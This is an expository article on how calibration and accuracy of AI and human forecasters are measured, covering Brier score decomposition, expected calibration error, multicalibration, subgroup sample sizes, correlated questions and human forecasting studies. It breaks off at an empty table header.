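# Calibration of AI forecasting systems across question types and time horizons

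## Calibration, accuracy and the scores that measure them

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, history and expert opinion, usually because no statistical model fits the question. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a central bank will raise rates in September or that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the year. People have competed at this in public tournaments for more than a decade, and in the past few years researchers have asked large language models the same kinds of questions.

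A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Most published comparisons of AI and human forecasters measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Much of the confusion about how good AI forecasts are comes from treating accuracy and calibration as the same thing.

### The forecasters

An AI forecasting system can be as simple as one model and one prompt. Metaculus, a platform where people compete to forecast public questions, runs bots of this kind. Each bot gets a standard prompt and usually a news search service, and returns a probability.

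Other systems add many more steps around the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model research the question independently, each choosing its own searches and following up on what it finds, and each produces a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the plain average of the ten forecasts only if it reports high confidence. Finally, a fixed formula pushes the result away from 50%, turning 80% into about 92%, because Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%.

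A score therefore measures the whole forecasting system, not the model alone. The *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which collected answers from 39 developers after Metaculus's Fall 2025 bot tournament, concluded that the system around the model matters much more once everyone is using frontier models.

"Human performance" is just as loose a phrase. It can refer to any of five groups:

- members of the public who answer a survey;
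- a platform crowd, such as the Metaculus Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of everyone forecasting on a question;
- Pros, the top forecasters whom Metaculus recruits and pays to answer around 100 of the questions in each bot tournament;
- superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment identified as top performers in forecasting tournaments;
- traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 80 cents implies a probability of 80%.

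The choice of group matters a lot. ForecastBench is a benchmark that puts the same questions to models and people. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, divides the questions into market questions, which come from forecasting platforms, and dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic and conflict databases. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score (an accuracy measure explained below, where lower is better) of 0.145 for the public, 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.108 for their own system. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Both human scores are based on the median forecast for each question, taken from about 49 survey answers for the public and about eight for the superforecasters, so the superforecaster score reflects a small crowd rather than an individual.

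That human record is also getting old. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones, so comparing them depends on an adjustment for question difficulty. The point is fair, though Good Judgment has an obvious stake in the comparison.

### Calibration and discrimination

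A forecaster who gives a 40% probability to every question in a set where 40% resolve yes is perfectly calibrated. The forecasts are still close to useless, because they give no reason to worry about one event more than another. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The blogger dynomight (2023) makes the same point with coin flips in *Are language models good at making predictions?* Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

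Forecasts can also be poorly calibrated but still help distinguish likely successes from likely failures. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to predict which open mathematical conjectures it would be able to resolve. Across 87 problems, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% for every problem, and far worse than the 0.093 for a flat 10%. Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. This statistic is the AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, for which chance is 50%. With only nine successes, it is a rough estimate. The forecasts could have helped someone decide which conjecture to try first, but would have misled anyone planning for the 54 proofs they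 implied.

Medicine has a cleaner example, because its two models discriminate almost equally well. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two formulas for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, checked on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, but the formula with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk. Under the traditional rule of treating anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated formula would have selected 110. Because the rule compares predicted risk with a fixed threshold, calibration errors lead directly to wrong decisions.

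### The Brier score and its parts

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score differs from a count of how often a forecaster leans the right way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both lean towards yes, so they are right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

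Alice wins because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Suppose events given probability $p$ actually happen with frequency $q$. The average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared gap is zero only when $p = q$, so moving the forecast up or down from there can only worsen the expected score.

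Many natural-looking scores fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. For the chance of rolling a six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80, so this rule would train both human and machine forecasters to exaggerate.

The same identity splits the Brier score into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced the standard version in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the questions by the probability they received. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions in group $k$, $p_k$ the forecast, $q_k$ the frequency with which those events happened, and $\bar{y}$ the base rate, the share of all the questions that resolved yes. Averaging the identity over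 the groups leaves a term $\sum_k w_k q_k(1-q_k)$, which equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the $q_k$ around $\bar{y}$. So

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, is the calibration error, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, is discrimination, and high is good. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on the questions. (The equation is exact when every forecast in a group is the same number, and approximate when each group is a range.)

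In an example with 100 questions, a forecaster assigns a probability of 20% to 50 of the events, and 10% of those happen. The forecaster assigns 80% to the other 50, and 70% of those happen. The base rate across all 100 is 40%.

- Reliability: both groups miss by ten points, so 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01.
- Resolution: both observed frequencies lie 30 points from the base rate, so 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09.
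- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. The table shows how other forecasters would have done on the same 100 questions. Its last two columns give measures defined below.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 50.0 | 0.10 |
| 40% on everything (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 51.0 | 0 |
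| 20% and 80%, as in the example | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 60.0 | 0.10 |
| The same, corrected to 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 61.3 | 0 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |

The forecaster in the example is exactly as miscalibrated as someone who puts 50% on everything, but far more accurate. Fixing the calibration improves the score only a little, from 0.16 to 0.15. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but never improves resolution. In practice, someone has to fit the correction on past forecasts that were miscalibrated in the same way.

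Real AI forecasts show a similar balance. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after mid-2025, without letting them search. For Claude Opus, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score to 0.181. Nearly all the remaining error came from failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is about what one would expect from a model without access to the news. On older questions, which its training data could have covered, discrimination was better (resolution 0.048) but calibration was worse (reliability 0.023), a difference the Brier score alone would not have revealed.

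*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, applies the same decomposition to an agent's Brier advantage over the market price, splitting it into a gain in resolution and a difference in reliability. An agent can therefore distinguish likely events from unlikely ones better than traders do and still get a worse Brier score than the market, if its probabilities are badly enough calibrated.

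Squared probabilities are hard to picture, so some leaderboards convert them. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

Higher scores on the index are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench converts to a little over 70, which is not the percentage of questions they got right. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the correct side of 50% every time but score 51. Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, it rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster's actual beliefs, though in their simulation this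 distortion had almost disappeared by ten independent questions. Converting Brier scores to the index does not change rankings as long as the scores are averaged first.

### Measuring miscalibration directly

Researchers use a reliability diagram to see calibration directly instead of inferring it from an accuracy score. They sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the share of events that happened in each bin against the probability stated. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Overconfident forecasts, which are too far from 50%, produce a curve flatter than the diagonal, while underconfident forecasts, which are too close to 50%, produce a steeper one. In 2023, dynomight plotted GPT-4's answers to 5,000 questions from the platform Manifold. Events given 20% happened 35–40%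 of the time and events given 80% happened 60–75% of the time, so GPT-4, which has long since been superseded, was clearly overconfident on these questions.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between the curve and the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts, with mean probability $\bar{p}_b$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_b$. Yang and colleagues treat ECE as the same thing as Murphy's reliability term. The two are close relatives, but ECE averages absolute gaps and reliability averages squared ones, which is why the worked example has an ECE of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.01.

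ECE and accuracy can rank the same systems differently. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with market prices on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them sports. The two had almost equal Brier scores, at 0.184 and 0.187, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.069. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report a larger ECE gap between two newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 came within one Brier Index point of GPT-6 Astra, but its ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra.

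Small samples inflate ECE, though. Wang and colleagues used 287 questions and ten bins. With that many independent forecasts spread evenly across the bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's ECE is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder to attribute to chance.

ECE also discards the direction of the error. A logistic regression keeps it:

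$$\text{logit}(q) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p)$$

A simple model of calibration is $\text{logit}(q) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$, where $p$ is the forecast and $q$ is the frequency with which events given that forecast happen. The logit of a probability is its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the forecast, which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, forecasts match frequencies.

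The intercept $a$ measures a tilt towards yes or no. It is the log-odds that events given a 50% forecast happen, so a negative value means they happen less than half the time. The calibration slope $b$ measures confidence. When $a = 0$, a slope of 0.5 means that events given 90% happen only 75% of the time, which is overconfidence, and a slope of 2 means that events given 75% happen 90% of the time, which is underconfidence. In the worked example, $a$ is about −0.67 and $b$ is about 1.1, so the forecaster's main error was leaning towards yes, and the forecasts were only slightly underconfident.

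Van Calster and colleagues warn that a calibration curve can stray from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1, because two numbers cannot describe every bend. Estimating the curve precisely takes more data. One suggestion is at least 200 events that happened and 200 that did not, and few forecasting tournaments have close to that many. When samples are small, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope.

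### Log scores and peer scores

Metaculus uses a different proper score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not, whereas the Brier penalty for the same mistake rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus prefers the log score for that reason, since many consequential questions have probabilities below 10% or above 90%. A peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, so the scores on any question sum to zero. The head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two teams, and 0 means equal accuracy. All of these scores measure accuracy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition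 of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that proper scores in general split into reliability and resolution terms, as the Brier score does, but a published peer score is a single number, so it does not show whether a team leads through better calibration, better discrimination or both.

### Four ways of splitting the questions

Every measure described so far pools a set of questions, so errors in one group can cancel errors in another. Four ways of grouping the questions matter most for AI forecasts.

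In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score varied by subject, from 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) to 0.205 on sports. This difference in accuracy may not reflect a difference in calibration, because some subjects are harder to predict.

Horizon is the time between a forecast and the question's resolution. Yang and colleagues found that models and markets both become more accurate as resolution approaches. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before resolution, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

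The base rate determines the uncertainty term of the Brier score, which is the score a forecaster gets by always stating the base rate. That score is 0.25 when half the events happen and about 0.02 when 2% happen, so when events are rare, a forecaster who knows nothing about individual questions can get a score that looks excellent on a leaderboard.

Answer format changes what calibration means. A yes-or-no question needs one probability, and a multiple-choice question needs several. A numeric question, such as next quarter's inflation rate, needs a probability distribution, and calibration requires that 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Metaculus's bot tournaments had only yes-or-no questions in the second half of 2024 and added the other formats in 2025. The Pro forecasters' lead in accuracy over the bots has tended to be larger on those added formats.

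## Why good overall calibration can hide errors in particular groups

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 incumbents a 70% chance of winning re-election and each of 100 products a 70% chance of launching on schedule. Of these, 85 incumbents win, but only 55 products launch on time. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the forecasts are 15 points too low for elections and 15 points too high for launches.

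| Questions | Forecast | Share that happened | Brier score | Brier score if the forecast had matched the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 elections | 70% | 85% | 0.1500 | 0.1275 |
| 100 product launches | 70% | 55% | 0.2700 | 0.2475 |
| All 200 | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |

The hidden errors raise the Brier score by 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. None of this counts as calibration error in the pooled decomposition, where reliability is zero and the loss appears as lower resolution, because the forecaster gave the same probability to two kinds of event with different chances. A correction that uses only the stated probability can't remove the loss, because it would move the forecasts for both groups together, and 70% is already the best single number for the mixture.

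The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions. With 150 elections and 50 launches, 77.5% of the events would have happened and the forecaster would have looked underconfident. With 50 elections and 150 launches, 62.5% would have happened and the forecaster would have looked overconfident.

### Calibration in many groups at once

The obvious repair is to demand calibration within each group. For a group $S$ and every forecast value $v$, the frequency of the event among the members of $S$ that received $v$ should be close to $v$:

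$$\left|\,\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = v,\ S) - v\,\right| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error. This is still a weak requirement if the groups are broad. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a lender that assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but its most creditworthy members get a number that is far too low.

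Multicalibration addresses this problem by requiring forecasts to be calibrated in every group of a specified collection, including groups that overlap. A question about whether Brazil's president will win re-election in two years might belong to the groups "elections", "Latin America" and "more than a year away", and the forecasts in each group would have to be calibrated.

The learning algorithm starts with any set of forecasts and looks for a group and a forecast value where the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than $\alpha$. It shifts those forecasts to close the gap, then searches again. If the shifted forecasts are a share $w$ of the total and the gap is $d$, the shift lowers the mean squared error by $wd^2$. That error can't fall below zero, so the search must end. In the example above, the algorithm would take two steps, each lowering the error by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125,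 which together remove the full 0.0225.

For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have a squared error within $6\alpha$ of that of the best predictor in any comparison set, where $\alpha$ is the calibration tolerance. The bound is loose, since a tolerance of one percentage point allows an extra squared error of 0.06, more than the errors in the example add in total. But they also show that the correction improves accuracy where it changes the forecasts a lot.

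The guarantee covers only averages within the groups in the collection. Extending it to every possible group would require perfect predictions, which no finite sample can support.

How much data does it take? In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original result, the number of past cases needed grows no faster than

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Adding groups is cheap: going from 10 to 1,000 only triples the bound. Precision is expensive, since halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by about 45.

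*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) later found that, when error is measured by ECE, multicalibration needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, and that this rate is achievable. Ordinary calibration needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times the data for multicalibration and four times for ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a forecaster can achieve it by always stating the base rate, which requires learning only one average.

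The cubic rate applies when the list of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a small fixed list, the rate stays at $1/\varepsilon^2$, because an evaluator can divide the questions into cells by group membership and estimate a frequency in each cell. But ten overlapping groups can create up to 1,024 cells, and few forecasting datasets have enough questions to fill them. The error measure in that work also weights each group by its size, so a group with 1% of the questions can never add more than 0.01 to the measured error, however bad its forecasts are. Anyone worried about a small but important group would need to examine it separately.

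*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating an existing predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated predictor. This result concerns very rich collections of groups. With a dozen named subjects and horizons, the computation is trivial, and the difficulty is a shortage of resolved questions.

### How many questions a group needs

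If events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, the observed frequency among $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n}$. For 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. The 15-point errors in the example are more than three standard errors, so 100 questions per group would be enough to notice them. For 25 questions, the margin is about 18 points, so 15-point errors could be due to chance.

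Smaller errors take far more data. For a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, a group needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} = 336$$

questions, all with forecasts near 70%. Even that is optimistic, because chance will push the observed gap below the two-standard-error line about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends choosing a sample size that gives a stated chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance of finding a 5-point gap, the same arithmetic gives about 660 questions. Comparing two groups is harder still, since both frequencies are noisy: a 5-point difference between them reaches two standard errors only with 672 questions in each.

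Wang and colleagues used a benchmark of 287 questions, which is large enough for a rough overall check. If the questions were split evenly across four subjects and three horizons, each combination would have only about 24, and sorting those by stated probability would divide them further.

### Why small groups look badly calibrated

Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE) because observed frequencies land above or below the forecasts by chance, and ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten questions in each of ten equal-width bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.10. The observed frequency would miss the forecast by an average of about 13 percentage points in the bins nearest 50% and about 6 in the outermost bins.

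Chance alone can produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 with 100 questions per bin, and a larger one with fewer questions. So if a study reports an ECE of 0.03 for 1,000 political questions and 0.10 for 100 economic ones, the forecaster may be equally well calibrated on both.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating models whose true error was known. It used a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. For a perfectly calibrated model with 200 forecasts and 15 bins, the estimated error was systematically large, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can also be downward. Each bin is itself a group of forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within it, and with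 unlimited data binning tends to understate the true error.

In their tests, using bins that each hold the same number of forecasts reduced the bias, as did two other estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin, and the other uses the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies still rise with the forecasts. Across ten image classifiers, choosing a recalibration method by standard ECE gave the best one three times, while choosing by the second of these estimators gave it seven times.

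A newer proposal, *V-ECE* (2026), fits a correction to the forecasts and estimates miscalibration by how much the correction improves forecasts on separate data. A badly fitted correction can only lower that estimate, so noise no longer appears as miscalibration, but real miscalibration can go undetected.

A simpler check, which needs no new estimator, is to simulate outcomes a few thousand times, treating the forecasts as the true probabilities, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the observed ECE.

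### Questions that share an outcome

This arithmetic assumes that questions are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. Prediction markets may list dozens of contracts on one election, covering who wins, by how much, and in which states. If a forecaster gives a party a 70% chance and 20 contracts depend almost entirely on whether it wins, nearly all 20 will resolve the same way. The observed frequency will be close to 100% or 0%, and neither result is much evidence about whether 70% was reasonable. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews a theorem showing that someone with coherent probabilities who doesn't learn the outcomes along the way should expect to look well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

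A common approximation for clusters of equal size multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. If 100 questions come from ten elections with ten contracts each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 100 questions therefore carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the 9-point margin becomes 21 points.

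Miller measured a similar effect on accuracy scores. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Overlooking such details seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

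Some clusters of related questions are harder to notice than questions about the same election. ForecastBench includes questions about temperatures at French weather stations. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.93 between the stations, so one warm week can determine the answers to many questions. Forecasts of the same question at different time horizons are also linked.

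The remedy is to compute error bars using events rather than questions as the unit. But events in the same period can also share causes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster could exploit this by betting heavily on one underlying variable, such as the winner of a US presidential election, and ranking first if the guess is right. It recommends testing on several separate periods.

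### Testing many groups

Anyone who checks enough groups will find one that looks miscalibrated. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from about two standard errors to three, so the 336 questions needed for a 5-point gap become about 770. Choosing a few groups before seeing the results means fewer tests, so the number of questions needed rises much less. If a group stands out only after the results are in, its miscalibration is still a hypothesis to test on new questions.

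Even a real group error is likely to look bigger than it is when the group is small and someone picked it out because it looked bad. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall one:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall gap} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{group gap} - \text{overall gap})$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the group's gap, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups. Suppose the overall gap is zero, $\tau$ is 5 points, and product launches forecast at 70% happened 55% of the time. With 25 launches, $s$ is 9.2 points and the estimated gap shrinks from 15 points to about 3. With 400 launches, $s$ is 2.3 points and the estimate stays above 12.

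Shrinkage goes back to the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James, and Kevin Murphy uses a version of it to limit source-specific corrections. It lowers the total error across groups, but it pulls a small group that really is unusual towards the average along with groups that only look unusual by chance. If mistakes in that group would have serious consequences, it makes sense to report the raw gap and its margin of error as well.

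### Groups have to exist before the outcome

The groups discussed so far, such as elections and launches, are ones a forecaster could have recognized in advance. Groups based on what happened later make good forecasts look bad. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives an 80% chance of rain to each of ten days in one city and 20% to the same days in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The first city's mayor could still complain that its dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

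Psychologists spent years studying the "hard-easy effect", in which people appear overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. These studies compared average confidence with the share of correct answers, which is a coarse test of calibration. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) show in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that chance alone can produce this pattern. For example, someone might have 75% confidence and a true accuracy of 75% on four sets of questions, but by luck score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. If the low-scoring sets are then labeled hard, the person looks five points overconfident on them and five points underconfident on the others. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed the published data and controlled for this artifact and a related one at the ends of the confidence scale, the effect nearly disappeared.

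Merkle proved in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that even judges who are perfectly calibrated on every item will almost always show the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. This happens because lucky correct answers raise a set's score and so lower its measured overconfidence. A claim that an AI system is overconfident on hard questions therefore means little if the "hard" questions are defined as the ones it got wrong.

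Judging forecasts only after disasters has a similar flaw. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with that of an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the extremist's. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecast.

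Sorting cases by the forecast itself is safe, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends it. Belot (2013) describes a more general rule from the statistician Philip Dawid that lets the choice of a case depend only on earlier outcomes and the current forecast. For AI forecasts, this rule extends naturally to anything known when the forecast was made, such as the subject, the source, the answer format or the scheduled deadline.

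Time horizon is the easiest grouping to get wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events happening by the end of the year, and 30 of them do, all before December. Those 30 questions resolve early, and the other 70 run to the deadline. If the questions are grouped by how long they actually took to resolve, the event happened in 100% of the early ones and 0% of the late ones, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Grouping by the scheduled deadline avoids this problem. A study that scores only the questions resolved so far can have the same bias, because a "will it happen by" question usually resolves early only if the answer is yes.

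### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Two forecasters who answer different questions may get different scores only because one had easier questions. In Kevin Murphy's data, the question explained 62% of the variance in accuracy, and the forecasting method explained less than 3%. If forecasters answer the same questions on the same dates, their scores can be compared directly, without a difficulty adjustment like ForecastBench's.

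It is also much more precise. The variance of the difference between two scores is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

and the last term is large when both forecasters do badly on the same questions. Suppose two systems each answer 200 questions, their Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and each system's score varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25. On separate sets of questions the standard error of the difference is 0.025, so the gap is well within the noise. On the same questions, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two systems' scores, the standard error falls to 0.008 and the gap is two and a half standard errors.

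*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that comparing two systems question by question, and averaging over repeated answers to each question, can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. This helps most within a single subject or time horizon, where there are the fewest questions.

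## How calibrated human forecasters and markets are, by subject and horizon

Human calibration varies by subject and horizon, so there is no single human standard for AI to meet. The best-known evidence of poor calibration comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Over almost 20 years, he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

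The experts' confidence exceeded the share of forecasts they got right by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the summary in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts within an expert's own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it.

Popular accounts often exaggerate these results. The study found that experts struggled to beat outsiders to their field and simple extrapolation from base rates. As Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, it did not show that experts were no better than chance. Most of the questions resolved within five years, so the study does not show whether longer-range forecasting is possible.

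### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and little prompt feedback. The Good Judgment Project, which he later helped run, tested what happens when forecasters get these things. It was one of five research teams in a tournament run by IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research. It did so well that IARPA dropped the other four teams after two years.

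Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. On average, volunteers gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% chance, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. The calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal except at the highest confidence levels. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, and forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total, came true 84% of the time.

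The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. Among people working alone, overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it. Among teams, it was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it. The benefit of training lasted the whole forecasting year. Calibration did not differ measurably between newcomers and people in their third year, or by self-rated expertise.

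Confidence and accuracy both rose as a question approached its closing date, but confidence was always slightly higher than accuracy. The worst errors came from near-certain forecasts made early in the period a question was open. That period averaged only 114 days, so the results are good evidence about calibration over weeks and months, but not over years.

The questions were also all geopolitical, and Moore and colleagues do not break calibration down by topic. IARPA tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. The analysis also leaves out the superforecasters, the group to which researchers most often compare AI. Part of the paper's case for good calibration is that the volunteers' Brier scores, 0.14 in a question's last week, were close to those of weather forecasters. But Brier scores measure overall accuracy, and good discrimination alone could have made the scores similar.

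### Forecasts five to 25 years ahead

Forecasts that look decades ahead are scarce, and many old ones cannot be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that imprecise wording is often a bigger obstacle for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones.

Tetlock and colleagues had a small set of precise long-range forecasts. As a sideline to the expert study, Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last questions resolved in 2022.

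| Questions | Horizon | Share that happened | Average forecast minus that share | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
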